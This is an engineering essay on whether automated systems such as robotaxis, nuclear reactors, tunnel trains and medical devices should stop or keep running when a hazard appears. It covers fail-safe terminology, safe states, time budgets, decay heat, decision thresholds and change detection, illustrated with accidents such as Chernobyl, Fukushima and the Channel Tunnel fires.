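# Shutdown or Intervention: How Automated Systems Should Respond to Sudden Hazards

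## The choice between stopping and continuing

Driverless cars, chemical plants, power grids and trading software all run for long periods with nobody at the controls. When such a system meets a sudden hazard, its programming or a person determines whether it stops or continues, and either choice can injure people. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three of them obstructed emergency crews, and one ambulance was delayed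 by 40 minutes, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA).

A rule of stopping and staying put would have spared the pedestrian the dragging. It is also roughly what the Waymo cars did.

### The range of responses

Designers have more options than stopping or continuing, and these differ in how much of the system keeps working. They face this choice, for example, when deciding how a driverless car should respond if its forward radar begins to give doubtful readings on a city street.

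Shutdown, the most drastic response, ends the car's operation and may also cut its power. Without power, the car loses its cameras and radio link and cannot move on command. A controlled stop also ends at a standstill, but the car steers and brakes until it stops and has some choice of where to do so. For road vehicles, engineers call this movement a minimal risk manoeuvre and the stopped state it aims for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance proposed for the United Nations' new rules on automated driving. The examples given are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway before stopping, and driving to the nearest parking spot. Under the guidance, each should end with the car fully stopped and the parking brake on.

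A system on hold stops its activity but keeps its power, monitoring and ability to act. To a bystander, a car on hold looks the same as one that has shut down, but only the car on hold can move aside for a fire engine.

The remaining options keep the car moving. In a degraded mode, it continues with reduced speed, scope or authority. A car that cannot detect objects as far away because a sensor has failed can still drive in a narrower set of conditions than its makers first intended. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from earlier work on restricted operation. The option furthest from stopping is full operation with intervention, in which the trip continues as normal while a controller or a person contains the hazard. A second radar might take over, or a remote worker might check the camera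 images and answer the car's query. Waymo employs a team to answer such queries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

One incident can involve several of these. For example, a car may slow down, pull over and wait with its systems on until a mechanic cuts the power an hour later. The choice between stopping and continuing also comes up again after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, study the remote operator who must decide whether to leave a car at the roadside, send it back into traffic or "limp" it to a better place. They find that regulations give the operator very little guidance.

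### Fail-safe, fail-operational and the safe state

Engineers have not always agreed on what to call a system's behavior after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the automotive literature in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found many papers that used terms without defining them, and others whose definitions conflicted. Some writers use "fail-operational" for a car that keeps just enough function to reach a stop, while others use it for one that keeps driving normally.

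Their taxonomy classifies a system's behaviour under a particular combination of faults, *f*, by a number, *o(f)*. This number is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is safe but no longer provides its function, and −1 if it is not safe. For a working system, the taxonomy then compares the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, which is what is expected without faults.

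| Term | Condition | Behaviour under the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | Provides its function at nominal performance or better, in a safe state |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | Provides its function below nominal performance, in a safe state |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | Ceases its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state |
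| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | Cannot maintain a safe state |

Stolte and colleagues consider a steering system in which a computer controls two electric motors, A and B, that turn the wheels together. When motor A develops a fault, a built-in mechanism ensures that it exerts no torque, so motor A has failed safe. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering system is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely, the system is fail-degraded. Stopping a part therefore sometimes lets the whole system continue.

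The labels also describe how a system responds to a particular combination of faults, rather than the system as a whole. A system with *n* possible faults has 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty faults, and the entire system is fail-safe only if its design covers every one. Car engineers often avoid this problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. Anyone who reads "fail-safe" in a specification should therefore ask which faults the supplier considered.

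All of this depends on what "safe state" means. Stolte and colleagues define it as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and they assume that people accept risk below some threshold.

A stopped condition is not necessarily a safe state, which must keep risk below an absolute limit. Brettin and colleagues quote the definition of a minimal risk condition from SAE, the engineering society whose vocabulary the car industry uses: a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. That reduction is relative to driving on, so even the least risky option available may exceed the limit. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane, with traffic approaching at full speed, may have taken the best option and still be unsafe. Braking to a stop can also be dangerous.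 Several members of the same group had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that, on their assumptions, the strategy can count as unsafe.

Official usage has been slow to separate the safe state from the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues point out that a draft of ISO 21448, one of the main automotive safety standards, equated the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the approval in June 2026 of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which use the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition". This wording is better, but according to SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026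 proposal on the reporting rules, the rules do not require manufacturers to report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe location, and they do not define an unsafe location.

Time is easy to leave out when judging whether a state is safe. Stolte and colleagues include no duration in their definition of a safe state, but a designer needs the risk to be acceptable and stay acceptable for a stated time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran their batteries flat and blocked traffic for hours. Whatever the risk was when the cars first stopped, they could not drive out of the way with flat batteries.

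Stopping can also endanger people outside the vehicle. Stolte and colleagues argue that one can judge whether a state is safe only by considering neighbouring systems, which on a road means the other traffic. A stationary, empty car endangers no passengers, but if it blocks an ambulance from reaching a patient, an analysis limited to the car will miss most of the harm.

### Three sources of sudden hazard

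The right response depends a good deal on the hazard's origin. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off its trip, in three groups: failures within the conditions its makers designed it for (its operational design domain), arrival at the limits of those conditions, and events "unexpected, unconsidered by design". Their first group puts broken hardware together with landslides and fog, but sorting by origin is more useful for choosing a response.

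Some hazards start as a fault inside the system, such as a dead sensor, a software error or a failed power supply. Designers can list these faults in advance and build self-tests for them. But the fault may also affect the equipment needed to respond. For example, failing brakes may not be able to bring a car to a controlled stop.

Other hazards come from a change outside the system. In *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, Campbell (2026) describes how Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after a storm, when several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A car in that position may have no fault for a self-test to find. When a fault is internal, stopping often removes the danger along with the function, since a steering motor that applies no force cannot steer the wrong way. But a car that stops in a rising flood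 is still exposed to the water.

The third source is a situation that the designers did not foresee. It may be something nobody imagined, but Kröger and Brettin also include hazards the designers could have foreseen but did not consider, combinations they excluded as too improbable, and known hazards that turn out larger than they assumed. The flood could also belong here, if the engineers had planned only for puddles. Such situations are awkward because they may not trigger an alarm. Koopman notes that the technical investigators of the Cruise crash found no hardware or software failure; the car mistook a run-over for a side impact and went on to the next step of its routine.

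Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational apply only to the first source. Stolte and colleagues state that their categories assume a sufficient specification and a full account of the technology's limits. These are missing for the third source and often doubtful for the second. The car industry has separate standards, with ISO 26262 covering malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering systems that work as built but still fall short. A car's computers, brakes and power supply can be fail-safe against every fault on the manufacturer's list, and the car may still have no good way to respond to a flooded street.

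### The time budget

Every response takes time, so an automated system must respond within a time budget. This is the interval between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a response still works. For a car that must stop short of an obstacle, school physics is enough to calculate it.

Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and an obstacle becomes visible 40 metres ahead. On a dry road the car can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. The distance it needs for braking is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to 13.8 metres. It must therefore begin to brake while it is still 13.8 metres away, and it covers the 26.2 metres before that point in 1.9 seconds. In general, with distance *d*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*:

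*time budget = d/v − v/(2a)*

The car has those 1.9 seconds to detect the obstacle, recognise it, decide what to do and apply the brakes. If this takes one second, the car stops about 12 metres short of the obstacle. If the car first sends the picture to a remote operator, who needs five seconds to look at it, the car hits the obstacle before the operator answers.

Small changes in the conditions alter the result a lot. On a wet road, where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the budget shrinks to 1.1 seconds, and a one-second reaction is barely fast enough. At 100 km/h on a dry road, the braking distance alone is 55 metres, so the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes the moment the obstacle comes into view. It can only brake to soften the impact or steer around the obstacle. At 30 km/h the budget is 4.2 seconds, more than twice the budget at 50 km/h. This is a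 large part of the case for degraded modes, because a system that slows down at the first doubtful sign has more time to find out whether it has to stop.

The time available to respond is counted from the first detectable sign of a hazard, whether or not the system detects it, so slow recognition uses up that time just as slow brakes do. In Koopman's timeline of the Cruise crash, the pedestrian entered the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the system commanded braking 0.53 seconds after that entry. Braking at the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided contact altogether.

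Once the car is stationary, there is usually far more time to decide what to do next, until the battery runs down, the water rises or a lorry comes round the bend. A good hold can allow minutes for a decision that would otherwise have to be made in a second, and that may be the best reason for choosing it over both shutdown and driving on.

### The order of decisions

Some of a designer's choices settle others, so it pays to take them in order. If a stretch of road offers no acceptable place to stop, for example, Kröger and Brettin suggest that the car should perhaps not drive there at all, and the question of what should trigger a stop on that stretch falls away. The sequence runs:

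1. Does a safe stopped state exist, and for how long does it stay safe?
2. Is stopping less risky than continuing, counting everyone it affects?
3. Which sign should trigger a stop, and how many false stops are tolerable?
4. How should the system stop, and where should it come to rest?
5. If it has to keep running, what controls it in the meantime?
6. Does the time budget leave room for a person to make the call, or must a machine do it?
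7. What happens if many units stop at once?
8. Who or what may restart the system, and after which checks?

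## Check whether a safe stopped state exists

Engineers often make shutdown the default response to a hazard, on the assumption that a stopped machine can do no further harm. A designer can check that assumption by asking four questions about the stopped state:

1. Does stored energy or heat remain after the stop?
2. Does the system's stability depend on active control?
3. Do other people or systems depend on the function?
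4. Is the place of stopping itself dangerous?

If the answer to one of these questions is yes, the stopped state needs something to keep it safe, such as cooling water or a way out for passengers, and the designer has to provide that before making shutdown the default. Stopping can still be an option, as with nuclear reactors, which operators routinely shut down even though every reactor stays hot afterwards.

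### Energy that remains after the stop

A crane that loses power still has its load in the air, and chemicals in a closed vessel can keep reacting after the feed valves shut. Nuclear reactors are a good worked example because a short formula gives the heat they still produce after shutdown.

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off "decay heat", which control rods cannot stop. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts this heat at 6 to 7% of a typical reactor's power, or 180 to 210 MW for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat.

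The Way–Wigner approximation describes how decay heat falls after shutdown:

*P/P*₀ ≈ 0.066 [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

Here *P* is the decay heat *t* seconds after shutdown, *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, and *T* is how many seconds the reactor had been running. For a year's operation, *T* is about 31.6 million. An hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600, so the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Their difference multiplied by 0.066 is 0.0107, so a 3,000 MW reactor still produces about 32 MW of decay heat.

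| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW |

The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, dropping by only a little more than half between the first hour and the end of the first day. Heating a kilogram of cold water and boiling it away takes about 2.6 megajoules, so 32 MW can boil off 12 kg every second. Over the whole first day, the fuel could boil off about 640 tonnes of water.

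These figures are rough. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, which deals mainly with spent fuel, formulas of this kind probably overestimate the heat by a factor of two or less. In the first hours they may underestimate it, since a commonly quoted figure for one hour after shutdown is 1.5%, or 45 MW. At either value, the fuel in a stopped reactor will eventually melt without enough cooling.

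On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered an automatic shutdown of the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The control rods went in and the chain reactions stopped, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators started up to power the cooling. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment while the fuel was still producing heat at roughly 1% of full power. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept two of the cores supplied with water, one for about a day and a half and the other for nearly three days. Workers could not restore adequate cooling in time, and all three cores melted.

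An engineer who asked only whether the reactors would shut down in an earthquake would have correctly answered yes, but would have had no warning of the accident.

### Stability that depends on control

Some systems stay within safe limits only because a controller keeps correcting them. A balancing robot, for example, falls over when its motors lose power. Such a system may be able to hold, because a hold keeps the controller running, but it cannot simply shut down. Engineers can test for this in simulation by switching off the controller and timing how long the system takes to leave its safe limits. If it takes two seconds, something else has to support the system within two seconds of a power cut.

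They need to repeat the test in several operating states, because the same machine may be stable in one and unstable in another. In the RBMK reactors used at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a rise in power tended to damp itself during normal operation. In some low-power states it tended to reinforce itself, so an operator or a control system had to counteract it.

The instruments were also worst at low power. With two control systems switched off, the operators had no readings from inside the core to show how the power was distributed. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an operator in this position might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, relying mainly on experience and intuition. Holding the reactor in this state was hazardous, but shutting it down from there turned out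 to be hazardous too.

### When stopping adds to the hazard

On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's unit 4 were testing a way to keep the reactor cool after a shutdown. They wanted to see whether a turbine coasting to a halt could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They had planned to run the test at 700 MW of heat but could not reach that level, and went ahead at 200 MW with almost all the control rods withdrawn.

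At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button to drive the rods in. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, by 01:23:43 alarms were signalling a surge and the power had passed 530 MW.

The rod design explains how the button could have raised the power:

1. Each of the rods involved had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hung below it. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.
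2. When the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the chain reaction at the bottom of the core grew stronger.
3. The absorbing section was meanwhile entering at the top. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of fission, had built up in the middle of the core, and the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. Absorbing neutrons at the top therefore did little to restrain the bottom.
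4. The extra power boiled more water. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so the power rose again and boiled more water still.
5. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, because the water in their narrow channels slowed them down. Fuel ruptured and steam pressure dislodged a 1,000-tonne plate, which jammed the rods about halfway, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

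The IAEA group judged that this effect, the "positive scram", was probably decisive, but it accepted that nobody may ever know for certain what started the surge. A competing explanation is that the pumps slowed with the turbine, so more water boiled in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator compensated without any rise in power. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but if he was right about the power, the rods are the more likely trigger.

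The dispute has limited importance for a designer because the shutdown system could add power in a state the reactor could reach. The IAEA group considered that unacceptable whether or not it was the final cause. The group also changed its mind about an automatic trip that the operators had blocked before the test. In 1986 it reported that the trip would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 it thought the trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

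Engineers had known about the effect for three years. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found it in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised design changes, but did not make them. Many of those involved apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

A stop command therefore needs its own hazard analysis, like any other action that could cause an accident. The analysis should cover the first moments of the stop as well as its end, and should start from every state the system can reach, including those that the operating rules forbid. At Chernobyl, rods that began fully withdrawn did not reduce the power as soon as they moved, although rods that began partway into the core would have. In a smaller example, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged and injured a pedestrian while pulling over, which was part of its routine for stopping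 safely.

If a stop works only under certain conditions, operators also need to see whether those conditions hold. At Chernobyl the relevant measure was the operating reactivity margin, roughly how many control rods' worth of absorption remained in the core. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators thought the margin mattered for keeping the power evenly distributed, but did not realise it also affected whether they could stop the reactor safely. The automatic protection system did not use the margin.

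### People and systems that depend on the function

A hospital ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who may be unable to breathe without it. Switching it off can cause such a patient brain damage within minutes, even though the machine itself has no dangerous store of heat and will not fall over. Stopping a life-supporting device like this one creates a hazard because its operation keeps the patient safe.

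Manufacturers therefore fit ventilators with backup batteries and loud alarms, and hospitals keep a hand-squeezed breathing bag within reach. The machine can then stop if a nurse takes over. Nobody can take over from an implanted pacemaker by hand, so many models respond to a serious internal error by switching to a simple backup mode that paces the heart at a fixed rate. This mode lacks some of the pacemaker's normal features but keeps the patient alive.

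The same device can need opposite responses in different uses. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, so a pump that delivers morphine should usually stop if it can no longer measure the dose. A pump that delivers noradrenaline may be all that maintains the blood pressure of a patient in shock, who can collapse within minutes if it stops. The manufacturer therefore cannot choose one safe state for both drugs. Staff must either enter the drug's name so that the pump responds accordingly, or keep a second pump ready.

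IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires manufacturers to identify a device's "essential performance", the clinical performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Designers in other fields could borrow the idea by listing everyone who relies on the system and how long each of them can manage without it. A patient whose ventilator stops has a few minutes, while a household whose heating controller shuts down on a winter night has perhaps several hours. Keeping the ventilator running therefore justifies more spending.

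### The place where the system stops

The Channel Tunnel has two rail tunnels with a service tunnel between them that serves as a refuge. In 1996 the operator, Eurotunnel, required the driver of a shuttle train carrying lorries to keep going if a fire broke out and leave the tunnel, so that firefighters could deal with the fire in the open.

On 18 November that year, security guards saw flames on a shuttle as it entered the tunnel from France with 31 passengers and three crew. The control centre told the driver to continue to an emergency siding in Britain. Eight minutes after the guards saw the fire, another alarm in the cab warned him to stop, according to Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2007). He made a controlled stop beside a door to the service tunnel, about 19 km in.

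The passengers were in a coach at the front, so the smoke trailed behind them while the train was moving. When the train stopped, the smoke moved forward and engulfed the coach, according to IFSEC Global's summary of the official inquiry. Commercial Motor's *The Fire* (1999) reports that smoke kept the driver in his cab, and that the train manager let more of it into the coach when he opened a door to look for the exit. Control staff then set the ventilation fans wrongly. Hope, writing in *Railway Gazette* the following spring, put the passengers' wait at 25 minutes, and all of them survived.

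Ignoring the alarm would have been risky, because driving out required a sound train and a live power line, and the fire threatened both. The driver still had 31 km to go, or about 19 minutes at the 100 km/h limit then in force. The fire had grown from about 1.5 MW before the tunnel to 10 MW by the time he stopped, and the alarm indicated a fault that could derail the train. *Chunnel staff at fault over train fire* (Ramesh, 1997) reported that the overhead power supply failed just after the stop.

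Eurotunnel followed the inquiry's recommendation to abandon the rule, and told drivers to stop and evacuate instead. The new policy had its first serious test on 21 August 2006, when another lorry caught fire. The passengers left in about four minutes and nobody was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch judged the policy effective, though this fire was fairly small and at the back of the train.

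Even under the new rule, the driver did not stop at once. When the order came, the train was approaching a cavern where the two running tunnels connect. Passengers there would have had to use stairs to reach the service tunnel, and the larger space would have made the smoke harder to control. He drove on past the cavern, which delayed the stop by about three and a half minutes. After stopping, he rolled forward a few metres to line the coach up with a door. About a minute later the overhead line tripped. In both fires the train lost power soon after stopping, so the crew had little or no chance to move it if they had stopped in a bad place.

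Eurotunnel later improved the stopping places. By 2010 it had completed four fire-fighting stations, two in each running tunnel, at a cost of €20 million, according to TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel fire investigation recommendations* (2016). Each can hold a whole lorry shuttle and spray it with a fine water mist. One reason for building them was the cost of fire damage. Hope reported that stopping a burning train inside the tunnel, instead of driving it out, increased the risk of structural damage, and that insurers expected to pay more than £200 million for the 1996 fire.

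A prepared place helps only if the train can reach it. *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel* describes a later fire in which the train lost power and stopped beyond the last station. All 42 people on board still reached the service tunnel in less than 15 minutes.

The service tunnel's safety also depends on active control. Fans keep its air pressure higher than in the running tunnels, so air flows out through an open door and keeps smoke from entering. If staff open too many doors at once, the pressure difference can reverse and draw smoke in. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch therefore supported the decision in 2006 to take the passengers out in slow service vehicles. Controllers could instead have stopped an approaching train in the other running tunnel to pick them up, which might have got them out up to 90 minutes sooner.

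### How to write down a safe state

The requirement "on a fault, the system shall enter a safe state" is incomplete on its own. The designer should also write down the condition that counts as safe, the resources needed to maintain it and how long it lasts. For a reactor, an operator can check the condition "chain reaction stopped and fuel covered with water". "Reactor shut down" is too vague, because it was true of Fukushima Daiichi as the cores melted.

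The available resources determine how long the stopped state stays safe. Suppose the 3,000 MW reactor loses its normal cooling at the moment of shutdown and has a tank of 1,000 tonnes of cold water that reaches the fuel without electric pumps and boils away. Adding up the decay heat over time shows that the water would last about 44 hours. Because the heat keeps falling, 2,000 tonnes would last almost five days. A real design would need a margin for errors in the formula and for water that leaks or never reaches the fuel.

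| System | Condition | Resources needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor after a trip | Chain reaction stopped, fuel covered with water | 1,000 tonnes of water and a route to the fuel that needs no power | About 44 hours, less a margin |
| Burning shuttle in the Channel Tunnel | Train stopped, everyone in the service tunnel | Working fans, few open doors | As long as the fans keep smoke out |
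| Failed ventilator | Nurse breathing for the patient with a hand-squeezed bag | A trained person, a bag and, for many patients, oxygen | Until the nurse tires or the oxygen runs out |
| Robotaxi on hold | Parked clear of traffic and emergency access, able to move | Battery charge, working sensors and radio | Until the charge is too low to drive away |

The entries should describe what is available during the hazard. A backup generator in a basement does not count as a resource in a flood, and a remote operator does not count if the hazard has cut the radio link.

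The designer can then compare how long the stopped state lasts with how long the next step will take, such as a repair, a rescue or a tow truck. In the 2006 fire, the evacuation took about four minutes, but the passengers only reached the French terminal two and a half hours after leaving the train. The service tunnel had to stay free of smoke for most of that time. If a stopped state lasts one hour and help takes two, it is not a safe state for that hazard, and the designer has to extend it or find another response.

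## Weigh stopping against continuing

Stopping is not always wise, even when a system has a safe stopped state. The stop itself usually does some harm, and the alarm that prompted it may be false. A designer can use a small model with only six numbers to weigh that harm and the chance of a false alarm against the danger of continuing.

### A threshold for stopping

Suppose a thermometer in an automated chemical reactor reads too high. Either the reaction is running away or the thermometer has failed. The control system can shut the reactor down, or it can intervene by turning up the cooling while production continues. The designer needs to estimate:

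- *p*, the probability that the hazard is real
- *H*, the harm a real hazard does if nothing contains it
- *S*, the harm of stopping, such as a spoiled batch and the dangers of starting up again
- *I*, the cost of intervening
- *q*, the chance that the intervention works
- *r*, the share of *H* that remains after a stop, because chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting

*H*, *S* and *I* can be in money, injuries or anything else, as long as all three use the same unit. The expected harm of each response is then:

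*stop: S + prH*

*intervene: I + p(1 − q)H*

Stopping costs *S* even if the alarm is false. Intervening costs *I*, and if the hazard is real it fails with probability 1 − *q*. Stopping is better when its total is lower, which rearranges to:

*p > (S − I) / (H(1 − q − r))*

This holds if stopping costs more than intervening (*S* > *I*) and leaves less harm behind (1 − *q* > *r*).

Let *H* be 1,000, *S* 20, *I* 2 and *r* 0.1, and suppose the extra cooling works 60% of the time. The numerator is 18 and the denominator is 1,000 × 0.3 = 300, so the threshold is 0.06. The system should shut down if the chance of a runaway is above 6%. Close to that threshold, stopping would still be the right policy even though about 94 of every 100 stops would be false alarms.

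If a better pump raises *q* to 0.85, the denominator falls to 50 and the threshold for stopping rises sixfold, to 0.36, even though the pump is less than 50% better. The threshold rises this much because it depends on the gap between the harm left after intervention (15% of *H*, on average) and after a stop (10%), and that gap is now small.

| Chance that intervention works (*q*) | Share of harm it leaves (1 − *q*) | Stop if *p* is above |
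|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 or more | 0.10 or less | Never |

When 1 − *q* is less than or equal to *r*, intervention leaves no more harm than a stop and costs less, so stopping is never better. The formula then divides by zero or gives a negative threshold. A negative threshold would wrongly suggest stopping every time, so software must check this condition before using the formula.

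The system can also ignore the alarm, at an expected harm of *pH*. Turning up the cooling is better than ignoring the alarm once *p* is above *I*/(*qH*), or about 0.3% when *q* is 0.6. The system should therefore ignore the alarm when *p* is below 0.3%, turn up the cooling between 0.3% and 6%, and stop above 6%.

Doctors have long used a version of this model to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile: 1/(1 + *benefit*/*harm*). In the reactor, a needless stop does 18 units of net harm and a necessary one brings 282 units of net benefit, so the formula again gives a threshold of 0.06. Thresholds in medicine vary just as widely. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, but want near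 certainty before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn about double counting. The model assumes that the size of the harm does not depend on the probability of the disease. That assumption fails if doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent. An engineer can make the same mistake by counting a hazard as real only if it would cause an accident, then discounting *H* for the chance that no accident happens.

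### When the intervention is weaker than expected

Overestimating *q* can cause more harm than underestimating it. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the designer believes the cooling works 85% of the time when the true figure is 60%. The system intervenes, and the expected harm is 82 units instead of the 40 from stopping, so the error adds 42. If the designer makes the reverse mistake, the system stops, and the expected harm is 40 instead of the 32 from intervening, so the error adds 8.

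Regulators faced this kind of choice after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called MCAS had malfunctioned and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the correct procedure, and relied on them to contain the fault rather than grounding the fleet.

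The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency's analysis also projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if the problem went uncorrected. A grounded aircraft cannot crash, so *r* is close to zero and the threshold for stopping depends on 1/(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.99, the threshold is 40 times as high as when *q* is 0.6.

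In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but CBS News reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 in a simulator in 2012 and that Boeing never told the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports the FAA's defence that it acted immediately on all the information available. That defence is fair for the simulator result but weaker for the 15 projected accidents, since the agency had produced that figure itself.

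### Waiting for better information

So far the model covers a single decision, made at the moment of the alarm, but often a system can also wait and check. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer allowed for this by splitting their threshold in two. Below the lower threshold the doctor rules the disease out, above the upper one the doctor treats it, and between them the best choice is to run a test.

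To put a value on waiting, suppose *p* is 0.1 and the cooling works 60% of the time. Stopping has an expected harm of 30 and intervening 42, so on present evidence the reactor should stop. But a second thermometer will settle the matter in 30 seconds. If the alarm is false, waiting avoids the 20 units of harm from a needless stop, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 on average. If the alarm is real, the reaction has another 30 seconds to build up before the stop. Call that extra harm *D*. Waiting is better when:

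*(1 − p)S > pD*

With these numbers, waiting is better if *D* is below 180. If *p* were 0.5, *D* would have to be below 20.

Economists call the gain from delaying a decision "quasi-option value", and first worked it out for choices such as whether to clear a forest. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that it depends on uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and the chance to learn something in the meantime. If the second thermometer shares a faulty cable with the first, there is no reason to wait for its reading, because it would add no information. With sudden hazards, the damage also nearly always grows during the delay, as the OECD points out it does in some other problems, such as climate change.

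Waiting also reduces the available options. After a certain point the reactor will be so hot that shutting it down achieves little, and *r* approaches 1. A stopping rule therefore needs to include the last moment when stopping is still useful, which the designer works out in advance, and an instruction for what to do after that. That moment can come well before the end of the time budget, because other responses may still work when stopping no longer does.

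### Detecting a change quickly

The evidence often arrives as a stream of noisy readings. Statisticians study this problem as "quickest change detection". The readings follow one probability distribution in normal operation and another after some unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change as fast as possible without too many false alarms. E. S. Page introduced a widely used method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM).

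CUSUM gives each reading a score, the logarithm of how much more likely that reading is after the change than before it. It adds the scores up, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*:

*Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score)*

Suppose the reactor's temperature readings, in suitable units, average 0 in normal operation and 1 during a runaway, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The score is then the reading minus 0.5. In this invented run the runaway begins at the fifth reading:

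| Reading | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

When *b* is 3, the alarm sounds on the fourth reading after the change. A simpler rule that trips on any single reading above 2 would not yet have detected the runaway, because it ignores earlier readings.

A higher *b* means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a much fainter change, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. CUSUM detects the shift 60 readings later with *b* at 2. Lowering *b* to 1 would have shortened that delay, but it causes a false alarm at reading 112.

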